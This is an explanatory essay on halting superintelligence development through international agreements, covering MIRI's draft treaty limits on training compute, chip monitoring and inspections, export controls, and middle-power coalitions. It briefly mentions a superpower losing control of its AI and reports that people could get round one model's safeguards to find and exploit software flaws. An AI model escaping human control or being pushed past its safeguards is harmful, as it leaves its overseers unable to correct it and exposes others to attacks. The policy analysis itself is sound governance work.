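Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, set out ControlAI's distinction between superintelligence and its precursors, meaning the chips, data centres, techniques and existing models that a developer would need to build it. They think every country should ban superintelligence immediately, whatever others do, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. Armies, scientists and businesses already rely on the precursors, so a country that gave them up alone would grow weaker. ControlAI therefore wants to limit precursors through agreements that take effect only when enough states have joined.

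For the same reason, ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. Companies could spend more on algorithms, run better models in the data centres they already have, or build abroad, while Chinese companies carried on as before. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that nearly 600-fold fall must come from cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms.

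This is a good argument that a domestic halt wouldn't be enough. It doesn't show that a halt would achieve nothing, since the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on data centres suggest they couldn't easily do without them. ControlAI's distinction also leaves the hard part of the demand unsettled. A ban on superintelligence itself requires a country to give up almost nothing until someone is about to build one, when it may be too late to enforce the ban, so nearly everything that inspectors could usefully check is a precursor. Yet ControlAI is vague about some of the triggers for pressure, suggesting sanctions on countries that "automate too much of their economy", whereas MIRI's draft gives numbers.

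### How much computing would be illegal?

The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of them for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies.

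Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second when it runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put its training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20 times the limit and would take the same thousand chips about 19 months. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use less precise arithmetic to get about 10^15 operations a second from each chip, which would shorten the 29 days to 12.

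| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 per second | Time at MIRI's assumed speed | MIRI's target for registering clusters this large | MIRI's view of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
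| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

Except for the largest clusters, each target falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish an illegal run at MIRI's assumed speed. The timetable is more lenient than the draft's own Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 chips.

The limit is so low that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A country that signed could keep running those models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so navies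 had to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Declared sites and inspectors

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site declared to the coalition. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory.

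Inspectors at these sites would have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could require connections that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow to train large models. They could also monitor power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

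A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The coalition could carry out up to 20 of these a year in any one country. But each would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory, though this would look suspicious. It could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for these vetoes by leaving both countries free to use satellites and spies, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

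Much of the equipment isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that most of those best suited to checking a treaty still need research or are speculative, while the ones governments could use now would help little. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only four include devices on or beside the chips to check what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record everything that enters and leaves a declared cluster without either side having to trust the other's hardware, but it doesn't cover undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into chips to take another two to five years, and they would rely on on-site inspectors until then. This would require many inspectors, but American regulators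 already keep two in every commercial nuclear power plant.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that no instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can take physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. MIRI's draft has inspectors count chips and operations instead, but the count is only a rough guide to danger and becomes less accurate as algorithms improve.

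### Limits that go out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

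To deal with this, the draft restricts research on more powerful or efficient training methods, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. The technical body would test newly trained models to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computing. If it found a danger, its director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require agreement from the United States and China.

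These measures might keep the limits useful if the research ban mostly worked. If it didn't, the limits would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Research is much harder to observe than a data centre, since someone can work out a better algorithm without using much electricity. One reply is that few people can do this work at the frontier. By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 such methods in rough order of priority, with separate groups for secret projects and declared organisations. The draft also restricts monitored training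 runs to a list of approved techniques, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar one would have evidence of illegal research.

This might catch a large company or a state laboratory. The authors admit that it would be less likely to catch a handful of people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers, and that tracking researchers could also help a repressive government. They argue that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That may justify the surveillance to someone who accepts the danger, but a government that doubts the danger would see only the drawbacks.

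The demands on other states are growing while governments wait, because events since 2025 have weakened another of the draft's assumptions. The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much just by running. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a country could obey every limit on training and still use existing models to do forbidden research. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and wrote that an agreement would then also have to control how people run models, which would require more invasive checks.

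### Small and hidden sites

An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. A thousand chips draw only 0.7 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If one per cent of the lower figure stayed hidden, those thousand chips would be enough for an illegal training run in a month or less. They would look for hidden chips by combining sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and inspections of buildings with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters that someone might have secretly converted to house them.

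*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared images and the records of companies that supply other specialised parts for data centres. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small clusters, which would make each cluster harder to spot. Some people have suggested that a state might put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal such sites, and says that nobody had seriously investigated this before.

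However, a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP at a hidden site would probably not be a catastrophe, though it would be a violation. Dozens of developers had passed that level by 2025 without disaster. To cause a catastrophe, a run of that size would also need much better algorithms, so the checks on chips and on research would both have to fail. This is the best reason for having both, although a government hiding chips would presumably hide its researchers too.

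A government could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips to try to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in little more than two days. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the time needed for such a breakout to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and believed that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

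### When the pressure would start and stop

A member that suspects another of cheating must first ask for an explanation, and the accused has five days to give one. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, if there is "credible evidence" that any state, signatory or not, is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The member should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency.

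The member doesn't need the Council's permission for this. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attack. The review would therefore give little protection to a smaller state worried that a superpower might use superintelligence as a pretext.

The draft gives the target more assurance about how an attack would end. The attacker must publicly state which activities it wants stopped and the conditions for ending its action, and must promise to stop when the target meets them. It may not use the action to take territory or change the target's government. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, or when the target verifiably hands over or destroys the chips.

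But a state outside the agreement that stopped its project would still face some pressure. The sabotage would end, but members could still refuse to sell the state AI chips and the machines that make them, because the draft reserves these for states that accept monitoring. A coalition that wanted quick compliance should say openly that the embargo would end only if the state joined, or the target might conclude that the promise to stop the pressure was false.

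A state that wants to leave must also give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. That would deter a country from joining just to build up its industry and then leave, but it might also discourage a hesitant government from joining at all.

The demand could start much smaller. Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China could begin by sharing information about their chips and AI projects, then notify each other before large training runs, and accept limits only after testing ways to check them. A government would find it easier to ask another to announce its next training run than to hand over its chips, and easier to reward it for agreeing. But these notices wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and if it arrives as soon as some forecast, there may not be time for all the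 stages.

### Could it work without every country?

Critics of the draft agreement say cautious countries would stop while reckless ones overtook them. MIRI accepts that countries outside the agreement would cause problems even if they weren't building superintelligence. They could host secret projects for members and attract researchers who had lost their jobs, and their less regulated companies could sell cheaper AI services. Monitoring these countries would also cost money, which might discourage small states from joining early.

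MIRI replies that most of these dangers shrink if outsiders don't have enough chips. Members would control the supply, and the chips already outside would wear out or become obsolete. The ban on assisting forbidden research would still apply to people who went abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement could face arrest. Members could also pay former AI developers to do safer work, and would offer countries that joined access to supervised computing for useful applications. In another proposal, posted on LessWrong, eva b takes MIRI's rules on training, chips and research as a possible framework and asks how a coalition that begins with a minority of states could press the rest to accept it.

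MIRI's argument works for a country with few chips, but an agreement still needs certain members. The draft estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both superpowers stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Those estimates date from 2025, and faster AI research could shorten them. MIRI also concedes that better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips outside the agreement, though it thinks this would take a poorly equipped state many years. An agreement could therefore probably survive without dozens of countries, but not without the United States or China. It would also be in serious difficulty without Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the machines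 needed to produce the most advanced chips.

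## Which economic levers exist, and how much could they slow AI development?

Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips but manufactures none of them. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits on silicon with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and chemicals largely from Japan. TSMC joins each processor to stacks of fast memory, mostly from SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Server makers build the chips into racks, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. At several of these stages, which analysts call chokepoints, so few firms can do the work that a government with authority over them could cut off supply to everyone else.

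Some chokepoints act much faster than others. Under a Dutch embargo, chip factories would keep the lithography machines they already have, so the embargo would mainly limit growth some years from now, unless ASML also stopped servicing old machines. If TSMC refused orders, the supply of new chips would run out within months, but the chips already in data centres would keep working for years. Only someone who controls those data centres, or their electricity, can reduce the computing power a project already has.

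| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it binds | How soon it acts | How a target can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | Anyone expanding an advanced chip factory | Years; months if servicing stops | Stockpile machines; get more out of older ones at higher cost |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | Nearly all designers of AI chips, including American ones | Months | Order through front companies; use factories elsewhere |
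| Fast memory | South Korea (SK hynix, Samsung) | The same designers | Months | Stockpile; buy from Micron in the United States; accept slower memory |
| Materials and tools | Japan | Chip factories everywhere | Weeks or months for chemicals, years for tools | Stockpile; develop other suppliers |
| Rare earths and minor metals | China | Makers of magnets, chips, chip tools and weapons | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Buy through third countries; recycle; open new refineries |
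| Chip design and cloud access | United States | Buyers of American chips and anyone who rents them | Hours for cloud access, months for chips | Smuggle; rent abroad; use domestic chips |
| Consumer markets | Large economies, such as the EU | Companies that need paying customers | Months or years | Sell elsewhere; rely on state money |
| Finance | Mainly the United States | Companies that borrow to build data centres | Days or months | Use profits, state banks or other currencies |
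| Energy | Host governments; makers of turbines and transformers | Mostly new data centres | Years; at once if a host cuts the power | Build elsewhere; generate power on site |

Restricting market access and finance works best against private companies, which need customers and lenders to pay for their data centres. It would do much less to a project that a government funds because it thinks national survival depends on it. Energy is mostly a domestic lever because the United States and China generate almost all their own electricity. Outsiders can do little more than refuse to sell them equipment.

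The states in the table are also less free to act than it suggests. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, which lets it restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. ASML's machines use light sources built in California, so if the Dutch government embargoed American chip factories, ASML could lose the parts it needs for its exports. Samsung and SK hynix need annual American licences to ship chipmaking tools, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre vendor Introl. The United States can therefore usually get its allies to use their levers against China, but those allies would find it hard to use them against the United States.

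### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just outside the limits, and BIS tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had sold between the two sets of rules.

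Nobody can measure the effect of the controls directly, because we can't observe how China would have fared without them. Introl's post mentions data suggesting that the gap in computing power between the two countries has widened since the controls began. This is weak evidence from a company with a commercial interest, though it fits the complaints of Chinese buyers. Even so, in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which observers saw as a major step towards the leading American systems, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Better algorithms could explain part of this progress, as could American chips that Chinese developers were not supposed to have.

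Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that reached a similar conclusion from numerical patterns in the models' published weights. Such patterns might reveal what kind of chip a developer used, but not where the chip was, so a company that smuggled Blackwells into Shenzhen could leave the same traces as one that rented them in Malaysia.

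The difference matters because renting was largely legal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Business Standard reports. On 16 November the United States tried to close this gap. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, as Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He has an interest in saying so, but his reaction suggests the rented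 chips were useful.

Enforcement has been uneven even within the US government. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was criticised because his department had not added the company to the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, though BIS would usually write regulations in this field itself. Export controls involve thousands of licensing decisions, so their effect depends on how firmly officials apply them. The United States took four years to deal with the rental of chips it had banned China from buying.

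### The chips Beijing didn't want

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind its newest. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing export licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States for testing and pay a 25 per cent tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow up to a million chips to be sold to China.

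Most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington approved for sale to China seem not to have arrived. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the official in charge of BIS pressed his staff to issue licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Beijing withheld permission for large imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

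Working together, 600,000 H200s could repeat GPT-4's training in about a day, assuming the training speed used earlier for the H100, which does arithmetic at about the same rate. China left them in storage because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Offering to lift a chip embargo in exchange for restraint would therefore give Beijing little reason to agree, since it has started to refuse the chips and has shown that it will give up a great deal of computing to become independent.

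### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials have also used export controls on AI models themselves. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of customers. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, after a warning that people could get round Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order to Bloomberg. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, calls the order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

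SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

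No other lever in the table has acted this quickly. The government cut off every user in the world almost at once, and within 18 days Anthropic had accepted conditions. But Anthropic is an American company under the American government's jurisdiction, and it could not move abroad that quickly. The order also applied only to the use of a finished model, so it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Foreign governments learned that the US could remove their citizens' access overnight, and some may conclude that they need their own frontier models.

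The order's legal basis is uncertain too. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found two new claims in it: that an AI model is itself a controlled item, and that letting a foreigner use one over the internet counts as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the department withdrew the order less than three weeks after issuing it. A government that wanted to use this lever for years would need clearer legal authority.

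### How China hit back

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking. In December 2024, soon after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

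The sharpest exchange came that autumn, when the United States published its Affiliates Rule on 30 September. The rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, including many Chinese subsidiaries. Nine days later China announced a nearly identical 50 per cent rule, along with controls on foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the rare earth controls as China's first detailed controls on goods made outside its borders. The threshold was 0.1 per cent of a product's value, so a component worth $1,000 could need a Chinese licence if it contained $1 worth of listed material.

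China aimed part of its rare earth export controls at AI. It would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced logic and memory chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* notes that the technical limits almost exactly match those in the American rules. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, described China as taking hold of a "switch" over the chip industry's materials, like the one the United States holds over its technology.

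The controls on foreign goods never took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and China suspended its October measures for a year. From 10 November, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, a technology control it had published about six weeks earlier (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so rare earths don't fully explain the US suspension, and the main chip controls stayed in place. But the episode shows that a country may have little time between applying economic pressure and facing a response.

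The truce now continues through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the rare-earth measures to 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later the United States issued its rule on rented chips, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China's licensing system remains in place, as does its ban on sales to the American military. American officials know that China can therefore bring back the wider ban at short notice.

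### How much time would an embargo buy?

Suppose the computing hardware available to frontier projects grows 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, which makes each operation three times as productive every year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computing a developer would have needed at the start to get the same result. Effective compute grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold in one year and 7.5 × 7.5, or about 56-fold, in two.

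Now suppose an embargo freezes the world's stock of AI chips. Algorithms alone then have to provide the 56-fold gain. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, this takes ln 56 / ln 3, or about 3.7 years, so the embargo delays the result by about 1.7 years.

This assumes that the freeze is immediate and covers everyone, that nobody has stockpiled or smuggled chips, and that existing chips don't wear out. It also assumes that effective compute is a fair measure of what AI can do and, most importantly, that algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace without new chips. Changing these assumptions changes the result a lot.

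| What changes | Years to a 56-fold gain without restrictions | With restrictions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Algorithmic progress is half as fast without new chips | 2.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Hardware growth slows to 1.5-fold a year instead of stopping | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| A project responds by taking five times its old share of existing chips | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, with or without restrictions | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

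Researchers test new algorithms by running them, so a chip shortage would probably also slow algorithmic progress, and the delay could be much longer than 1.7 years. But an embargo would leave the target country with the enormous stock of chips it already has. Companies now use many of their chips to serve customers, and the government could order them to use those chips for training instead. If that gave its main project five times as much computing power, it would cancel nearly all of the delay. An embargo would therefore work far better with some control over how people use existing chips.

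The lithography lever is closest to the third row, because existing factories would keep producing chips. Stopping TSMC's production of AI chips would be closer to a full freeze. The calculation also depends on the freeze applying to everyone. If the United States is ahead and only China loses its chips, China falls further behind, but the date when someone first builds superintelligence doesn't change.

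### Does a lever break when someone pulls it?

A common objection to export controls is that they push the target to do without the exporter. Since the United States blacklisted the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019, Huawei has led an effort to build a Chinese chip supply chain that sanctions can't break, according to a study by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network. According to the chapter on Huawei, the controls may defeat their own purpose by producing a more capable Chinese industry, one that might welcome further separation. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200s fits this account. American allies react the same way to pressure from China, and Washington now urges other governments to find minerals outside China.

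This objection is a good one against controls that a government expects to keep for decades, but it is weaker if the danger is close. ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop the most advanced lithography, and a country that needed ten years to copy it would still be short of chips for most of that time. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can accept that the controls will be useless by 2036, but someone who expects it in 2050 should worry that an embargo today will leave nothing to bargain with when it matters. The decision therefore depends heavily on forecasts, which is a problem because they differ widely.

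Gradual controls may be a poor compromise because they give the target warning, time to stockpile and a reason to invest in alternatives, while each step delays it only a little. A sudden and complete embargo would cause a longer delay, but the target would also see it as far more hostile.

### Who pays for it?

Most levers also hurt the state that uses them. Taiwan's economy depends on TSMC, which depends heavily on orders for AI chips. South Korean memory makers and Japanese makers of chipmaking tools would lose some of their best customers if their governments restricted exports. Rare earths are an exception because China earns little from them compared with the value of the foreign goods that need them. This helps explain why Beijing could threaten so much so quickly.

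The cost of the November rule to Nvidia is disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said it would not affect total revenue because the company already had more orders than it could fill. If she is right, the rule costs Nvidia almost nothing only because other customers will buy the chips, which would then train AI somewhere else. A control that slowed AI everywhere would have to leave chips unsold, and Nvidia would lose much of its business. Those who control the other economic levers would face similar losses, and supporters of a ban need to say who would compensate them.

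Supporters of economic pressure can argue that even hundreds of billions of dollars is a small price if the alternative is a serious chance of extinction. A government that accepts the danger would find this hard to dispute. But particular companies and workers would bear the cost immediately and lobby against it, while the benefit of preventing a disaster would be hard to see.

### Controls that win a race and controls that end one

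Almost all the evidence so far comes from controls that the United States designed to stay ahead. The January rule on H200s protected the supply of chips to American customers. The November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as long as they file monthly reports. Republican congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Neither rule would slow an American company trying to build superintelligence.

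The limits also allow enough computing for training runs that MIRI's draft agreement would forbid. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre can serve Chinese customers without a licence as long as it gives them no more computing than about 750 H100s provide. That may be a sensible limit for keeping China behind, but at the training speed used earlier, 750 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

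A bigger difference is that China could not end the American controls by giving up superintelligence. The controls apply to companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of what they are building. A coalition that wanted to stop everyone from building superintelligence could use today's licensing offices and customs checks, but it would have to start by applying them to American companies.

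The suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests that economic pressure on the United States is possible. But in that case Beijing wanted relief from American trade restrictions, and it didn't ask the United States to stop building anything.

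## Could a coalition of middle powers put pressure on the United States and China?

Countries that cannot build frontier AI may have more reason than either superpower to use economic pressure against it, because they would share in any disaster and have little influence over whoever won the race. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), these middle powers can use their markets, regional influence and regulation to affect how companies deploy AI models. Few of them can expect to catch up. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power in AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the rest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

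### Betting on a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, 2025) examines what would happen to middle powers if no agreement stopped the race. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best system also improves its systems fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The paper predicts one of three outcomes. A superpower could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals whatever they did. A superpower could lose control of its AI. Or a superpower that saw it was losing could start a major war by attacking the leader's AI programme while it still had the chance.

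A middle power acting alone has two ways to resist, and the authors think both are weak. Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers would probably build their own within a few years. Even that delay could matter if superintelligence is close. A country with nuclear weapons, such as France, could threaten to use them. But AI advances gradually, so nobody could say which step would trigger a nuclear strike, and a nuclear threat doesn't allow for a smaller punishment first.

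Most middle powers would fall back on a strategy known as the Vassal's Wager, in which they ally with one superpower and hope it wins. The bet succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rival and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nobody can force it to. Suppose the patron has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its ally's sovereignty. The bet would then have about a 22 per cent chance of success.

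That figure makes the alliance look worse than it is, because a neutral country would also suffer if the AI escaped or the superpowers fought. The only harm the alliance adds is the loss of independence, and it may bring protection and trade in return. Joining the alliance looks foolish mainly when compared with stopping the race, if middle powers can do that.

Some countries have also made a good deal with a superpower. The London think tank Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The Emirates gave up on full technological independence and used their capital and energy to win access to advanced American models. But the United States currently needs foreign money and electricity to build its data centres. A country with superintelligence might need neither, and the warning is about that later period.

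Their model also depends on the leader's advantage continuing to grow. They concede that the future becomes much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development. Competitors have so far copied the leaders fairly quickly. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated in a June interview that they lag by about four months (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, 2026). He expects the lag to lengthen as companies keep their best models to themselves.

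### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The same four authors have designed a treaty for countries that would rather stop the race than bet on its outcome. Members would accept limits and inspections such as those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Unlike under that draft, members would start without the superpowers and try to make them join.

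Treaty members would first restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, controlling exports of AI hardware and software and limiting imports of AI services. A Dutch company could no longer freely sell chipmaking machines for use in American AI, and a German company might lose access to ChatGPT or Claude. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, since its members may not trade certain chemicals with nonmembers. But those chemicals matter to a few industries, while businesses of every kind now use the AI services that members would be giving up.

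If an outsider went on to more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions on particular people or companies, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. The treaty would set out in advance which research crosses each red line and how members would respond, and they would all act at once. A superpower could see exactly what would trigger the next penalty, and it would have to spread its retaliation across the whole coalition instead of singling out the first country to act.

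In extreme cases, members could go beyond economic pressure and use military force. The treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence. International lawyers would contest that claim.

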